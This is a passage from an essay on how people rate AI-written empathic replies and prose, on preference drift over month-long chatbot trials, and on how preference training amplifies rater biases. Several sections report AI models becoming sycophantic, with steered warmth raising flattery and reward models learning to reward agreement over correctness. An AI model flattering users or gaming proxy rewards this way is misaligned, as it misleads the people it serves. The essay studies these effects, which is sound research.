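People's refusal to plug in may be weaker evidence than Nozick thought. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking people to suppose that their present lives were a simulation and to say whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half wanted to stay. So some of the reluctance to enter the machine is probably attachment to the life people already have. But many chose to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if they care only about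 experience.

The comparison is also limited, because people in Nozick's machine don't know they are in it, while someone who knowingly talks to a chatbot isn't mistaken about what it is. The thought experiment is therefore a strong argument against hiding that a text came from an AI, but a much weaker one against AI support itself.

### The case for ignoring the label

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can really empathise. If those people feel understood and cared for, their lives may go better. Human empathy is also limited. People tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers and favour their own group, while ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies in the researchers' informal tests. The researchers point out that viewers can care about a television character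 they know is fictional, so knowing that a chatbot has no feelings need not cancel its effect.

On this view, the lower rating looks like a loss for the reader. In Rubin's study, people who read replies labelled as AI thought less of them and felt worse afterwards than people who read similar replies labelled as human. If the words could have comforted the first group, their attitude to the source took away some of that comfort.

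In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton gives a reason to think the label matters less. He argues that an AI's reply combines what many people have written to comfort each other, much as the average of many guesses at a cow's weight combines what the guessers know. This explains well why the wording is so skilful, but it is a weaker answer to Perry, because none of those people were thinking of Maryam.

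Other evidence suggests that part of the penalty is prejudice against AI. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made a headline seem less accurate even when it was true and a person had written it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that people rated medical advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when it was labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. Advice attributed to a doctor using AI was rated no better than advice attributed to AI alone. Perry's argument can explain the lower rating for empathy, but not the similar drop in reliability. A press notice from Nature Asia reports that an AI label lowered ratings of the poems on 13 qualities.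 Porter and Machery had asked about 14, including rhythm and imagery, so the label must have lowered ratings for at least one of those two, though neither depends on who wrote the poem.

The dispute becomes more tractable if we ask, for each quality, whether the author's identity could change it.

| What readers judge | Could it depend on the author? | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Is it easy to understand? | No | None found for medical advice |
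| Does the poem have good rhythm and imagery? | No | Lower for at least one of them |
| Is the headline accurate? | No, though the author may be a clue | Lower |
| Has the writer detected the person's feelings? | Partly | No clear effect for relationship advice |
| Does the writer share those feelings? | Yes | Lower |

The lower rating in the second row is a mistake, and a company would do better to keep it out of its training data. The third row is less simple, because it's reasonable to be wary of a source that sometimes invents facts, but checking the headline is better than marking it down. In the last row, readers need the label to judge the message. Message B, the volunteer's reply to Maryam, begins "The evenings were the worst for me too." If an AI had written it, that sentence would be false, and a reader would be right to think less of it.

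Readers can also have good reason to welcome an AI label. In the first three of Raveendhran and Foulk's six experiments, people who had just suffered a small slight, such as a rude remark, worried less about being judged when their support came from an AI, and felt better as a result. An AI can be easier to confide in because nobody is there, even though this also makes its sympathy seem hollow. The experiments covered only minor upsets and measured feelings right afterwards.

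### What blind ratings leave out

A company that trains only on blind ratings treats the whole effect of the label as prejudice, whether or not anyone there meant to take that side. This might seem harmless, since training usually compares one AI output with another and the label would be the same for both. Write u for the score an output earns from its wording, and c for what it loses when readers know that an AI wrote it. With the author known, output A leads output B by

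(uA − cA) − (uB − cB) = (uA − uB) − (cA − cB)

If the loss is the same for every AI text, cA − cB is zero and the label doesn't affect training. But Rubin and colleagues' findings suggest the loss is larger for replies that stress shared feeling.

Suppose a model writes two replies to Maryam, "I know how empty the evenings feel" and "The evenings sound like the hardest part." Again with invented numbers, the first earns 0.6 for its wording and loses 0.5 once she knows an AI wrote it, while the second earns 0.4 and loses 0.1. Blind raters would prefer the first reply, which claims shared experience, by 0.2, and informed readers would prefer the second by 0.2. Training on the blind ratings would push the model towards the reply that works best if Maryam thinks a person wrote it.

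Real models seem to avoid the crudest version of this. The ones Gueorguieva and colleagues tested told no personal stories, presumably because other parts of training discourage them. Phrases that hint at fellow feeling are harder to rule out, and training a reward model on blind ratings gives it no signal to score them lower.

Inzlicht and colleagues think empathic AI could do a lot of good, but they call it "dishonest and manipulative" to offer it without disclosing that it is an AI. If companies always disclose this, every user will know that the replies come from an AI, and blind ratings would then describe how people react in a situation users are never in.

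A reward model also can't learn from blind ratings when Maryam would rather hear from a person, because that preference isn't a feature of any text she might receive. To find out, someone has to ask her before the reply arrives, as Wenger and colleagues did with their participants.

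## How preferences change with repeated contact

If Maryam says tonight whom she would rather hear from, a month of nightly conversations with a chatbot might change her answer. A change in preference caused by repeated contact with the thing preferred is called preference drift. Most of the experiments described so far could not detect it because their participants read a few texts on one occasion. Two large trials have since tracked, over about four weeks, how much people enjoyed talking to an AI or whether they wanted to do it again. The evidence on AI-written poems, stories and articles is much more limited.

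### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, as when people return to a café they enjoy, but a heavy smoker may get little pleasure from the twentieth cigarette of the day and still find it hard to skip.

A rating given right after a conversation mostly measures liking. Wanting appears in other ways, such as when people miss the conversations after they stop. It is hard to tell from a single session whether liking and wanting will later diverge.

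Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for such a separation in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions about a month later.

The AI was Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, and the researchers varied how much it behaved like a friend. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. From these pairs they computed a steering vector, v, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards the first kind of reply. If a stands for the activations at one layer of the model, the steered model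 works with

a + λv

A positive λ makes the model warm, so it jokes, talks about its feelings and shows a personal interest in the user. A negative λ makes it distant and businesslike, and λ = 0 leaves it unchanged. Each participant kept one of five settings all month (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of following one. When the researchers simulated such attempts on strongly steered versions, the model's manner barely changed.

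They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. Memory did not clearly affect how much people enjoyed the conversations.

### The warm model's shrinking lead

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the AI was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm models scored 11 points higher than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models had fallen by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the distant ones had risen by 0.19, so after n further sessions the lead was

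11 − (0.17 + 0.19)n = 11 − 0.36n

With n = 19, this gives the 4 points. The warm models' lead would reach zero at n = 11/0.36, or about 31 sessions, two or three weeks after the trial ended. But the study stopped at 20 sessions and did not test whether the trend would have stayed linear. Novelty often wears off quickly at first and then more slowly, so the warm models might have kept a small lead.

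More than half of the change came from higher ratings of the distant models. Ratings of the warm models fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, so it would be an exaggeration to say that people tired of them. It is at least as accurate to say that people underrated the distant models at first.

The table gives the average lead of the warm models over the whole month, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

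| Measure | Lead of the warm models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | Lead shrank |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (no clear difference) | Lead did not clearly change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell for all models, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose for all models, faster for warm ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | 5.8 | Compared only at the start and end |

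Participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, whereas friends usually come to understand each other better. This is more worrying than their falling enjoyment, since the excitement of a new friendship fades too. They may have felt less understood because the replies became predictable, as the template described earlier would suggest, though Kirk and colleagues did not test this.

The sadness is harder to interpret. It was measured with one question a week, and most of the rise occurred in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. People can be sorry when any pleasant routine ends. To get evidence from behaviour, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After the month, 44% said goodbye,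 and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people who had had a single session. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Overall, users of warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of distant ones, partly because many users of the most distant model also did.

Data on how much people want AI company are better evidence that repetition matters. After four weeks, people who had used a warm model wanted it more than people who had used a distant one. A single session had no clear effect on this desire a month later.

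None of this measurably improved people's emotional or social health, which the researchers scored by combining standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties. The effect of warmth on emotional health was tiny at most, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the result for social health was similar. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Everyone in these comparisons used an AI, so a month of such conversations may still have helped, but a warm manner added no lasting benefit. Warm models lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more right after a conversation, but this effect faded too.

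Participants' enjoyment and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, apparently because the friendliness put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see how other chatbots compared. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the typical one from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28. Steering the model to be warmer also made it flatter people more. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, but some of what participants enjoyed as warmth may have been agreement.

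### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend for each participant, because averages can hide people who moved in opposite directions. They measured liking with ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting with the weekly question about sadness.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

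Most people's liking for the AI rose over the month. Kirk and colleagues regard the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. "Dependency" is a strong word for what they measured, because the table counts only the direction of each trend. Someone whose enjoyment slipped by a point counts the same as someone who had come to dislike the conversations.

The figure also covers all five settings. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a distant one, about one more fell into this group, and the odds ratio was 1.28. Write p for the share with a warm model and q for the share with a distant one. Then

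p − q = 1/23 and [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)] = 1.28

These equations give a p of about 25% and a q of about 21%. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a distant one. It was one extra person in 11, and the same calculation gives 27% for the first group and 18% for the second. Warmth and personal topics probably make liking and wanting diverge in some people. But nearly one in five people showed the pattern after a month of discussing policy with a distant model, so much of the 23% must have some other cause, such as sadness that a paid and fairly enjoyable study was over.

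### Asking for one partner and getting the other

Kirk and colleagues' participants had no human partner to compare with the AI. Shi and colleagues studied the choice between an AI and a human partner in three short studies with 1,951 people, and then in a month-long one. In the short studies, people recalled an important emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The AI was the choice of 75.5% of people in the first study, 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third.

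Wenger and colleagues' participants, by contrast, mostly asked for a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that the format explains the difference. Wenger's participants received one written reply, whereas Shi's expected a live conversation with a stranger, who might judge them. This fits the beliefs of Shi's participants, who on average expected a person to be more supportive than the AI (d = 0.43) but also more judgemental (d = 0.71). Those who chose the AI expected a larger difference in judgement (d = 1.17), while those who chose a person expected none. Shi and colleagues also used people's own experiences instead of imagined ones, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Wenger and colleagues' fourth study did too. Nobody has yet offered the same people both a single reply and a conversation to see whether their choice changes.

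In the second and third studies, participants then had a five-minute conversation with a randomly assigned partner. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Among people who had asked for the AI, those who got it enjoyed the conversation 1.09 points more on a seven-point scale than those who got a person, and rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher. Among people who had asked for a human, those who got the AI rated empathy and enjoyment no higher than those who got a person, but they were about half a point more satisfied.

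A language model rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not the person had asked for an AI, so the replies themselves don't explain the difference. The same kind of reply apparently means more to someone who wanted one from an AI, and a blind experiment that gives everyone an AI reply cannot show this.

Afterwards, participants said whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the AI's score is 0.85 higher than the person's in the first group and 0.18 lower in the second. Talking to a different partner for five minutes was therefore enough to reverse the preference a company would have recorded.

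Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. Their group sizes suggest a different emphasis. Before the conversation, 68% of the people who then talked to the AI had asked for an AI (358 of 529), compared with 62% of those who then talked to a person (258 of 415).

| Partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
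| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Person | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from participants who became keener on people after talking to one. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the first question offered "another participant" and the last offered "a human stranger". But the change in wording is unlikely to have made the human option more appealing, so it probably does not explain the large drop in the second row.

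The change in beliefs helps to explain the change in preferences. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to a human found their partner 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. They did not find the human more supportive than expected, and those who had asked for a human found their partner 0.69 points less supportive. People who talked to the AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than expected and 0.52 points less judgemental. People had therefore underestimated the AI's ability to console them and overestimated the risk that a stranger would judge them.

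### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

A preference stated minutes after a conversation may not last. For their fourth study, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI and asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some received personal topics, some received impersonal ones, and some could talk about anything. At the start and end, 981 people said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick several options, so the percentages for AI and humans add up to more than 100.

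| Conversation topics | AI, start to end | Change | Human, start to end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 |
| Everyone | 25.4% to 31.9% | +6.5 | 82.1% to 76.5% | −5.6 |

The impersonal group, in the third row, also used ChatGPT every day, but its preferences hardly changed. Familiarity with the chatbot is therefore not enough to make people want to confide in it. The change seems to depend on people having talked to it about themselves, or having been free to. Emotional support accounted for only 9.6% of the open group's conversations, compared with 43.1% of the personal group's, yet the open group's preference for AI rose almost as much. Either a few such conversations are enough, or people can learn that an AI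 is good to confide in while using it for other things. The open group is also the closest to ordinary use. Its drop in preference for humans was not clearly different from the impersonal group's, so the evidence that AI displaces people is weaker than the evidence that it becomes an additional option.

The starting gap between the groups, 31.6% against 20.2%, is wider than random assignment would normally produce, perhaps because so many people left or were excluded. The study analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people it enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, and the personal and open groups still moved significantly more towards AI. But people who complete a month of daily tasks may like chatbots more than most people do.

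The researchers also counted certain behaviours in the conversations. The more often ChatGPT validated a person's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in validation went with nearly double the odds. Expressions of empathy and affection had similar associations. Validation like this appears in almost every AI reply to a person in distress. It may win people over, but people who already like confiding in an AI also tell it more about their feelings, which gives it more to validate. Adjusting for their first answer removes only part of this problem.

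In the short studies the human option was a stranger, but in this one it could be anyone, including a close friend. This is probably why more than four-fifths of participants chose a human at the start. It also makes the decline more notable, since some participants may have been comparing the AI with their friends. But these were answers to a questionnaire, and nobody checked whom participants turned to the next time they were in trouble.

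### How people can enjoy something less and choose it more

In one month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues asked people how good each conversation was, and the appeal of a warm AI faded. In the other, Shi and colleagues asked which partner people would pick, and preference for AI grew. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a choice of partner depends on the alternatives and on what people expect from each.

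Suppose Maryam expects to rate a chat with the AI 50 out of 100 and a chat with a volunteer 65, so she asks for a volunteer. One night no volunteer is free, so she tries the AI and rates it 75. From then on she chooses the AI. Over the next month her rating slips to 70 as the novelty wears off, but that is still above the 65 she expects from a volunteer. She enjoys the AI less than she did at first, but chooses it more often than before she tried it because she has learned that it is better than she expected. Her choice can be explained without supposing a craving. The short studies fit this account, because people found the AI more supportive than they had expected.

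Now suppose her rating slips to 55 and she still opens the chat every night. That would be wanting without liking, which learning could not explain. To find such people, researchers would have to record how much they enjoy both partners and which one they then choose. Neither trial did this. Kirk and colleagues' participants never rated a human partner, and Shi and colleagues' month-long study reports choices without daily ratings of enjoyment. The rising sadness and the 23% are reasons to look for wanting without liking, but they don't establish that it is common.

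The convenience of AI may also keep people from correcting a mistaken fear of being judged. People in the short studies overestimated how harshly a stranger would judge them, and learned this by talking to one. If Maryam talks to the AI instead, she never tests her fear. Each conversation makes her opinion of the AI more accurate but doesn't change her opinion of volunteers. Even without addiction, her preference for AI would rest partly on this mistake. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage people in emotional conversations to contact others as well, which would give them a chance to correct it.

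### Exposure to AI writing

Taste in writing could drift in a similar way. Readers who see a lot of AI prose might come to find it normal or get sick of it. There are good reasons to expect either outcome. The direct evidence is more about individual words than whole texts.

In the best experiment on words, reported in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. Researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. When asked to choose the better label for an object, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time,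 where 50% would mean no influence. The short game had therefore slightly changed which words people preferred, as well as which they used. But people also pick up words from human partners, and the experiment tested the effect only over minutes and with neutral words like "mug".

Outside the laboratory, Yakura and colleagues found that in unscripted podcasts about science and technology, the use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT used often, rose to about 44% above the level they expected without ChatGPT. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, found a similar pattern in news writing. Words overused by an OpenAI model became 15.1% more common on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparable words became 4.5% less common. The increase occurred in 26 of the 34 languages. AI may have written parts of some articles, so these figures may reflect both use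 of the tool and changes in people's own wording.

Juzek thinks repeated exposure is a plausible cause. People tend to like things they have encountered before, partly because familiar things are easier to process, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If this applies to prose, readers should come to like AI's style more, much as Kirk and colleagues' participants warmed to the distant model.

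Familiarity can also make a style easier to recognise and dislike. The use of "delve" on podcasts later fell, and in a sample covering all subjects it ended up 35% below the expected level. Newer models use the word less, which would explain a return to normal, but a fall well below normal suggests that some speakers were avoiding it. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports that online discussion and formal writing moved towards AI style in early 2023 and then partly back, which it also attributes to avoidance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) gives a different explanation. In 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, the best-known AI words peaked in 2024 and then declined, but denser wording and a wider vocabulary remained. Because only some of the suspicious words declined, the paper argues that writers had not become more careful and that newer models had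 probably stopped producing those words.

Both explanations may be right, since people can only avoid the signs they know about. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) studied public accusations that texts were written by AI. Wikipedia has an essay that lists the supposed signs, and a popular software tool uses the list to strip them from text. Writers then feel pressure to avoid the same words, even if they have never used AI. Exposure to AI writing can thus change what counts as good human writing by making some of it look AI-written, while features that nobody has listed continue to spread.

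### What writers and judges accept

People who write with AI seem willing to accept text that sounds less like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them were allowed to use an AI model. About half of the 55 had it write much of the text. They found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI did, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. In the experiments in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers could edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers had expected. Neither result shows that the writers' tastes changed, because they might have accepted such text the first time they saw it.

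In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks for a week, some with ChatGPT's help, and tested them again after 30 days. Without ChatGPT, the quality of the students' ideas returned to its earlier level, but the ideas of those who had used it stayed more alike. This suggests a lasting effect on what people produce, though the sample was small and the study did not measure whether the students had come to prefer such ideas in other people's work.

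Expert readers don't necessarily come to dislike AI style as they see more of it. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, showed 20 language-technology researchers pairs of passages from scientific papers, each pair containing an original and a version polished by GPT-3.5. The researchers found the polished versions clearer (d = 0.38) and more exciting (d = 0.26), with no clear difference in trustworthiness. In interviews afterwards, five were generally negative about AI writing. The researchers had presumably read plenty of AI writing at work by then, so familiarity had not made them dislike it when it was unlabeled. Familiarity may even have made them like it, but nobody had tested the same people a few years earlier.

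Standards can also shift without anyone's taste changing if AI does some of the judging. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-written reviews of the same papers, submitted to a leading AI conference in 2026. A detection program classified about a fifth of the conference's reviews as AI-written, although the rules forbade such reviews. Human reviewers commented more often on clarity and relevance, while the AI-written reviews focused more often on reproducibility and scalability. The AI-written reviews also gave slightly higher scores, an average of 4.43 versus 4.13. Authors who want good reviews therefore have a reason to emphasize reproducibility and scalability, even if no human reader has come to care more about them.

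Nobody seems to have followed ordinary readers through months of AI-written fiction or poetry. A trial could randomly assign people to read mostly AI-written or mostly human-written stories, and have them rate new, unlabelled passages of both kinds at the start and several times afterwards. If the first group's ratings of AI prose fell, first impressions would be too favourable, as they were for the warm chatbot. A rise would mean that readers had grown to like AI prose more. Such a trial would be hard to run because participants would also meet AI writing in their email and the news. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, likewise says that proving the link to AI would require tracking individual speakers for years and recording how much AI-generated language each of them encountered.

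## What happens when a model is trained on these ratings

Even if a company accepts blind ratings as its preference target despite what they leave out, the model it trains can end up far from what the raters wanted. The company has to combine the choices of people who disagree, and reinforcement learning then exaggerates whatever preference remains. The reward model may also have learned to reward traits that often accompany good replies, such as length or agreement, instead of what makes a reply good.

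### Pooling raters who disagree

In the fiction contest run by Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted AI prose won 57.4% of lay readers' choices for quality and 26.5% of trained readers'. If trained readers supply a fraction w of the judgements in a mixed pool, AI's share of all the choices is

0.574(1 − w) + 0.265w = 0.574 − 0.309w

This equals one half when w = 0.074/0.309, or about 0.24.

| Judgements from trained readers | AI's share of all choices | AI's lead in score |
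|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 54.3% | 0.17 |
| 24% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 42.0% | −0.32 |
| All | 26.5% | −1.02 |

With 24% trained readers, the reward model would score the two styles as equally good, although neither group considers them equal. This happens because the groups' opposite preferences cancel out.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model. A rater's literary training is one example. The paper's own example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most students then have a little less to read, but poorer students lose information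 they need to afford college.

As an invented example, suppose hearing about the grant reduces the benefit of the reply by 1 point for each of the 80% who are well off and increases it by 20 points for each of the other 20%. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But four raters in five prefer the reply without it, so the Bradley–Terry formula scores the reply that mentions it ln(80/20) = 1.39 lower. The raters' choices show which reply each person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them.

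Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove more generally that, given enough data and pairs drawn evenly from all possible outputs, a reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count. This voting-theory rule scores each option by the average share of choices it wins against the others, and it can give surprising results. Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to Maryam: the AI's long message (A), the volunteer's message (B), and a clumsy copy of B (C). Sixty raters rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

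| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A, because everyone prefers B to C. Without C in the comparison, A would have won. In training, the competing replies usually come from the model itself, so a reply's score can depend on what else the model wrote.

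Pooling is often harmless, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks outputs by their average benefit if raters' disagreements are random and follow the same pattern for every output. Careless raters, for example, add noise that averages out over enough comparisons. The fiction readers' disagreements don't meet this condition, because trained readers consistently marked down one style. More data would not solve the problem, because when raters differ in hidden ways, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

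Average benefit gives more weight to people with stronger preferences, so it is not always the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a company should at least know when its raters disagree systematically. The researchers' method can help detect this by giving each output a range of possible scores instead of a single one.

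Researchers tested a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. They used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the model had no information about which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%. Accuracy at predicting which replies people found helpful dropped only from 68% to 66%.

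### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Once the company has its scores, it trains the language model to earn high ones, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. If this training runs to completion, the probability of each output y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the model would have written y before this training, r(y) is the score, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". For two outputs A and B, it follows that

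π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((rA − rB)/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(rA − rB) is the odds that raters choose A over B. Training therefore multiplies the model's starting odds of writing A rather than B by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Lay readers chose AI prose with odds of 57.4 to 42.6, or 1.35 to 1, a score gap of 0.30. If the model starts out equally likely to write in either style, the result depends on β as follows.

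| β | Odds of writing in the AI style | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 to 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 400 to 1 | 99.7% |

With β = 1, the model's outputs would match the raters' split, but with β = 0.1, 19 in 20 outputs would be the kind raters preferred, even though many readers would struggle to explain that preference.

Amplification also makes the choice of raters matter more. With β = 0.1, the model would favour the AI style by about 6 to 1 if trained readers made a tenth of the judgements, but the human style by about 25 to 1 if they made half.

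This simplified calculation treats each style as a single output and assumes that training reaches the optimum, though real training usually stops earlier. The value of β also has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these details.

Amplification is often what a company wants. If 57% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question, the model should give that answer every time rather than 57% of the time. Amplification is a problem when a 57–43 split means that different people want different things. The formula treats both cases the same way, so someone has to decide which kind of question the raters were answering.

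### Why the outputs grow alike

After this training, a model that could console someone in a hundred ways will mostly use the few that score highest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrowing can happen even when many answers are equally good, because raters prefer familiar text. They call this preference typicality bias and attribute it partly to the mere exposure effect.

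To test for the bias, they used a dataset in which raters had scored replies for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that were rated equally correct. They then measured how probable each reply was according to a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no preference training. They describe the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

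where r_true is the real usefulness of a reply and α is the strength of the bias. If raters did not care about familiarity, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters found the more predictable reply more helpful.

However, the more predictable of two equally correct replies may be better because it is clearer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of AI models as writers and judges, points out that improbable text is often defective. α may therefore partly measure a reasonable preference for clear writing.

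Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When several outputs are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, which makes likely outputs even more likely. Suppose a model can tell four equally funny jokes about coffee, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, so the power is 5.

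| Joke | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 79% |
| Second | 30% | 19% |
| Third | 20% | 2% |
| Fourth | 10% | Less than 0.1% |

The first joke was only slightly more familiar, and no rater thought it was funnier, but training made it the model's standard joke. A similar process may explain why the models in the template study paraphrased, validated and advised in almost every reply, though nobody has tested this directly.

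*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which studies the character names that AI stories repeat, cites evidence that preference training reduces the variety of a model's answers, while training it to imitate good answers preserves that variety. After preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness. This is less worrying than the same result would be for stories, because consistency can be useful on factual questions.

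Further training does not always make a model repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the human writing they are meant to match, and that training a model to imitate that writing can correct either too much or too little variety.

Replacing human raters with AI doesn't remove the bias, because AI judges also tend to prefer text they find predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that training after the base stage makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. This makes it somewhat less likely that each round of training will strengthen models' preference for predictable writing and so make them worse judges for the next round.

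The lost variety can also be partly recovered. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, the models' creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Preference training seems to have made the less familiar answers rare without removing them.

### Learning the cue instead of the quality

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict raters' choices. Suppose users are right in 80% of their claims, and raters always choose the correct reply. The reply that agrees with the user then wins 80% of the comparisons. If the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it will learn to score agreement ln(80/20) = 1.39 higher than disagreement. With β = 0.1, the trained model would agree about a million times as often as it disagreed, including when the user was wrong. Real reward models do better than this because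 they can recognise many false claims, but the example shows how training on ratings that always favour the correct reply can produce a sycophantic model.

Length can mislead a reward model in the same way, because longer answers often contain more useful information. AI judges are known to favour longer answers, and researchers have developed scoring methods that correct for this.

Raters may also rely on such cues themselves. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people who have no real opinion will still give a rating if the task requires one. When a reply has both strengths and weaknesses, raters may judge it by whichever feature stands out, and time pressure encourages them to rely on superficial features. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public chatbot comparison site, says that answer style affects votes and is hard to separate from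 real preference. A fast response may also make an answer seem more reliable.

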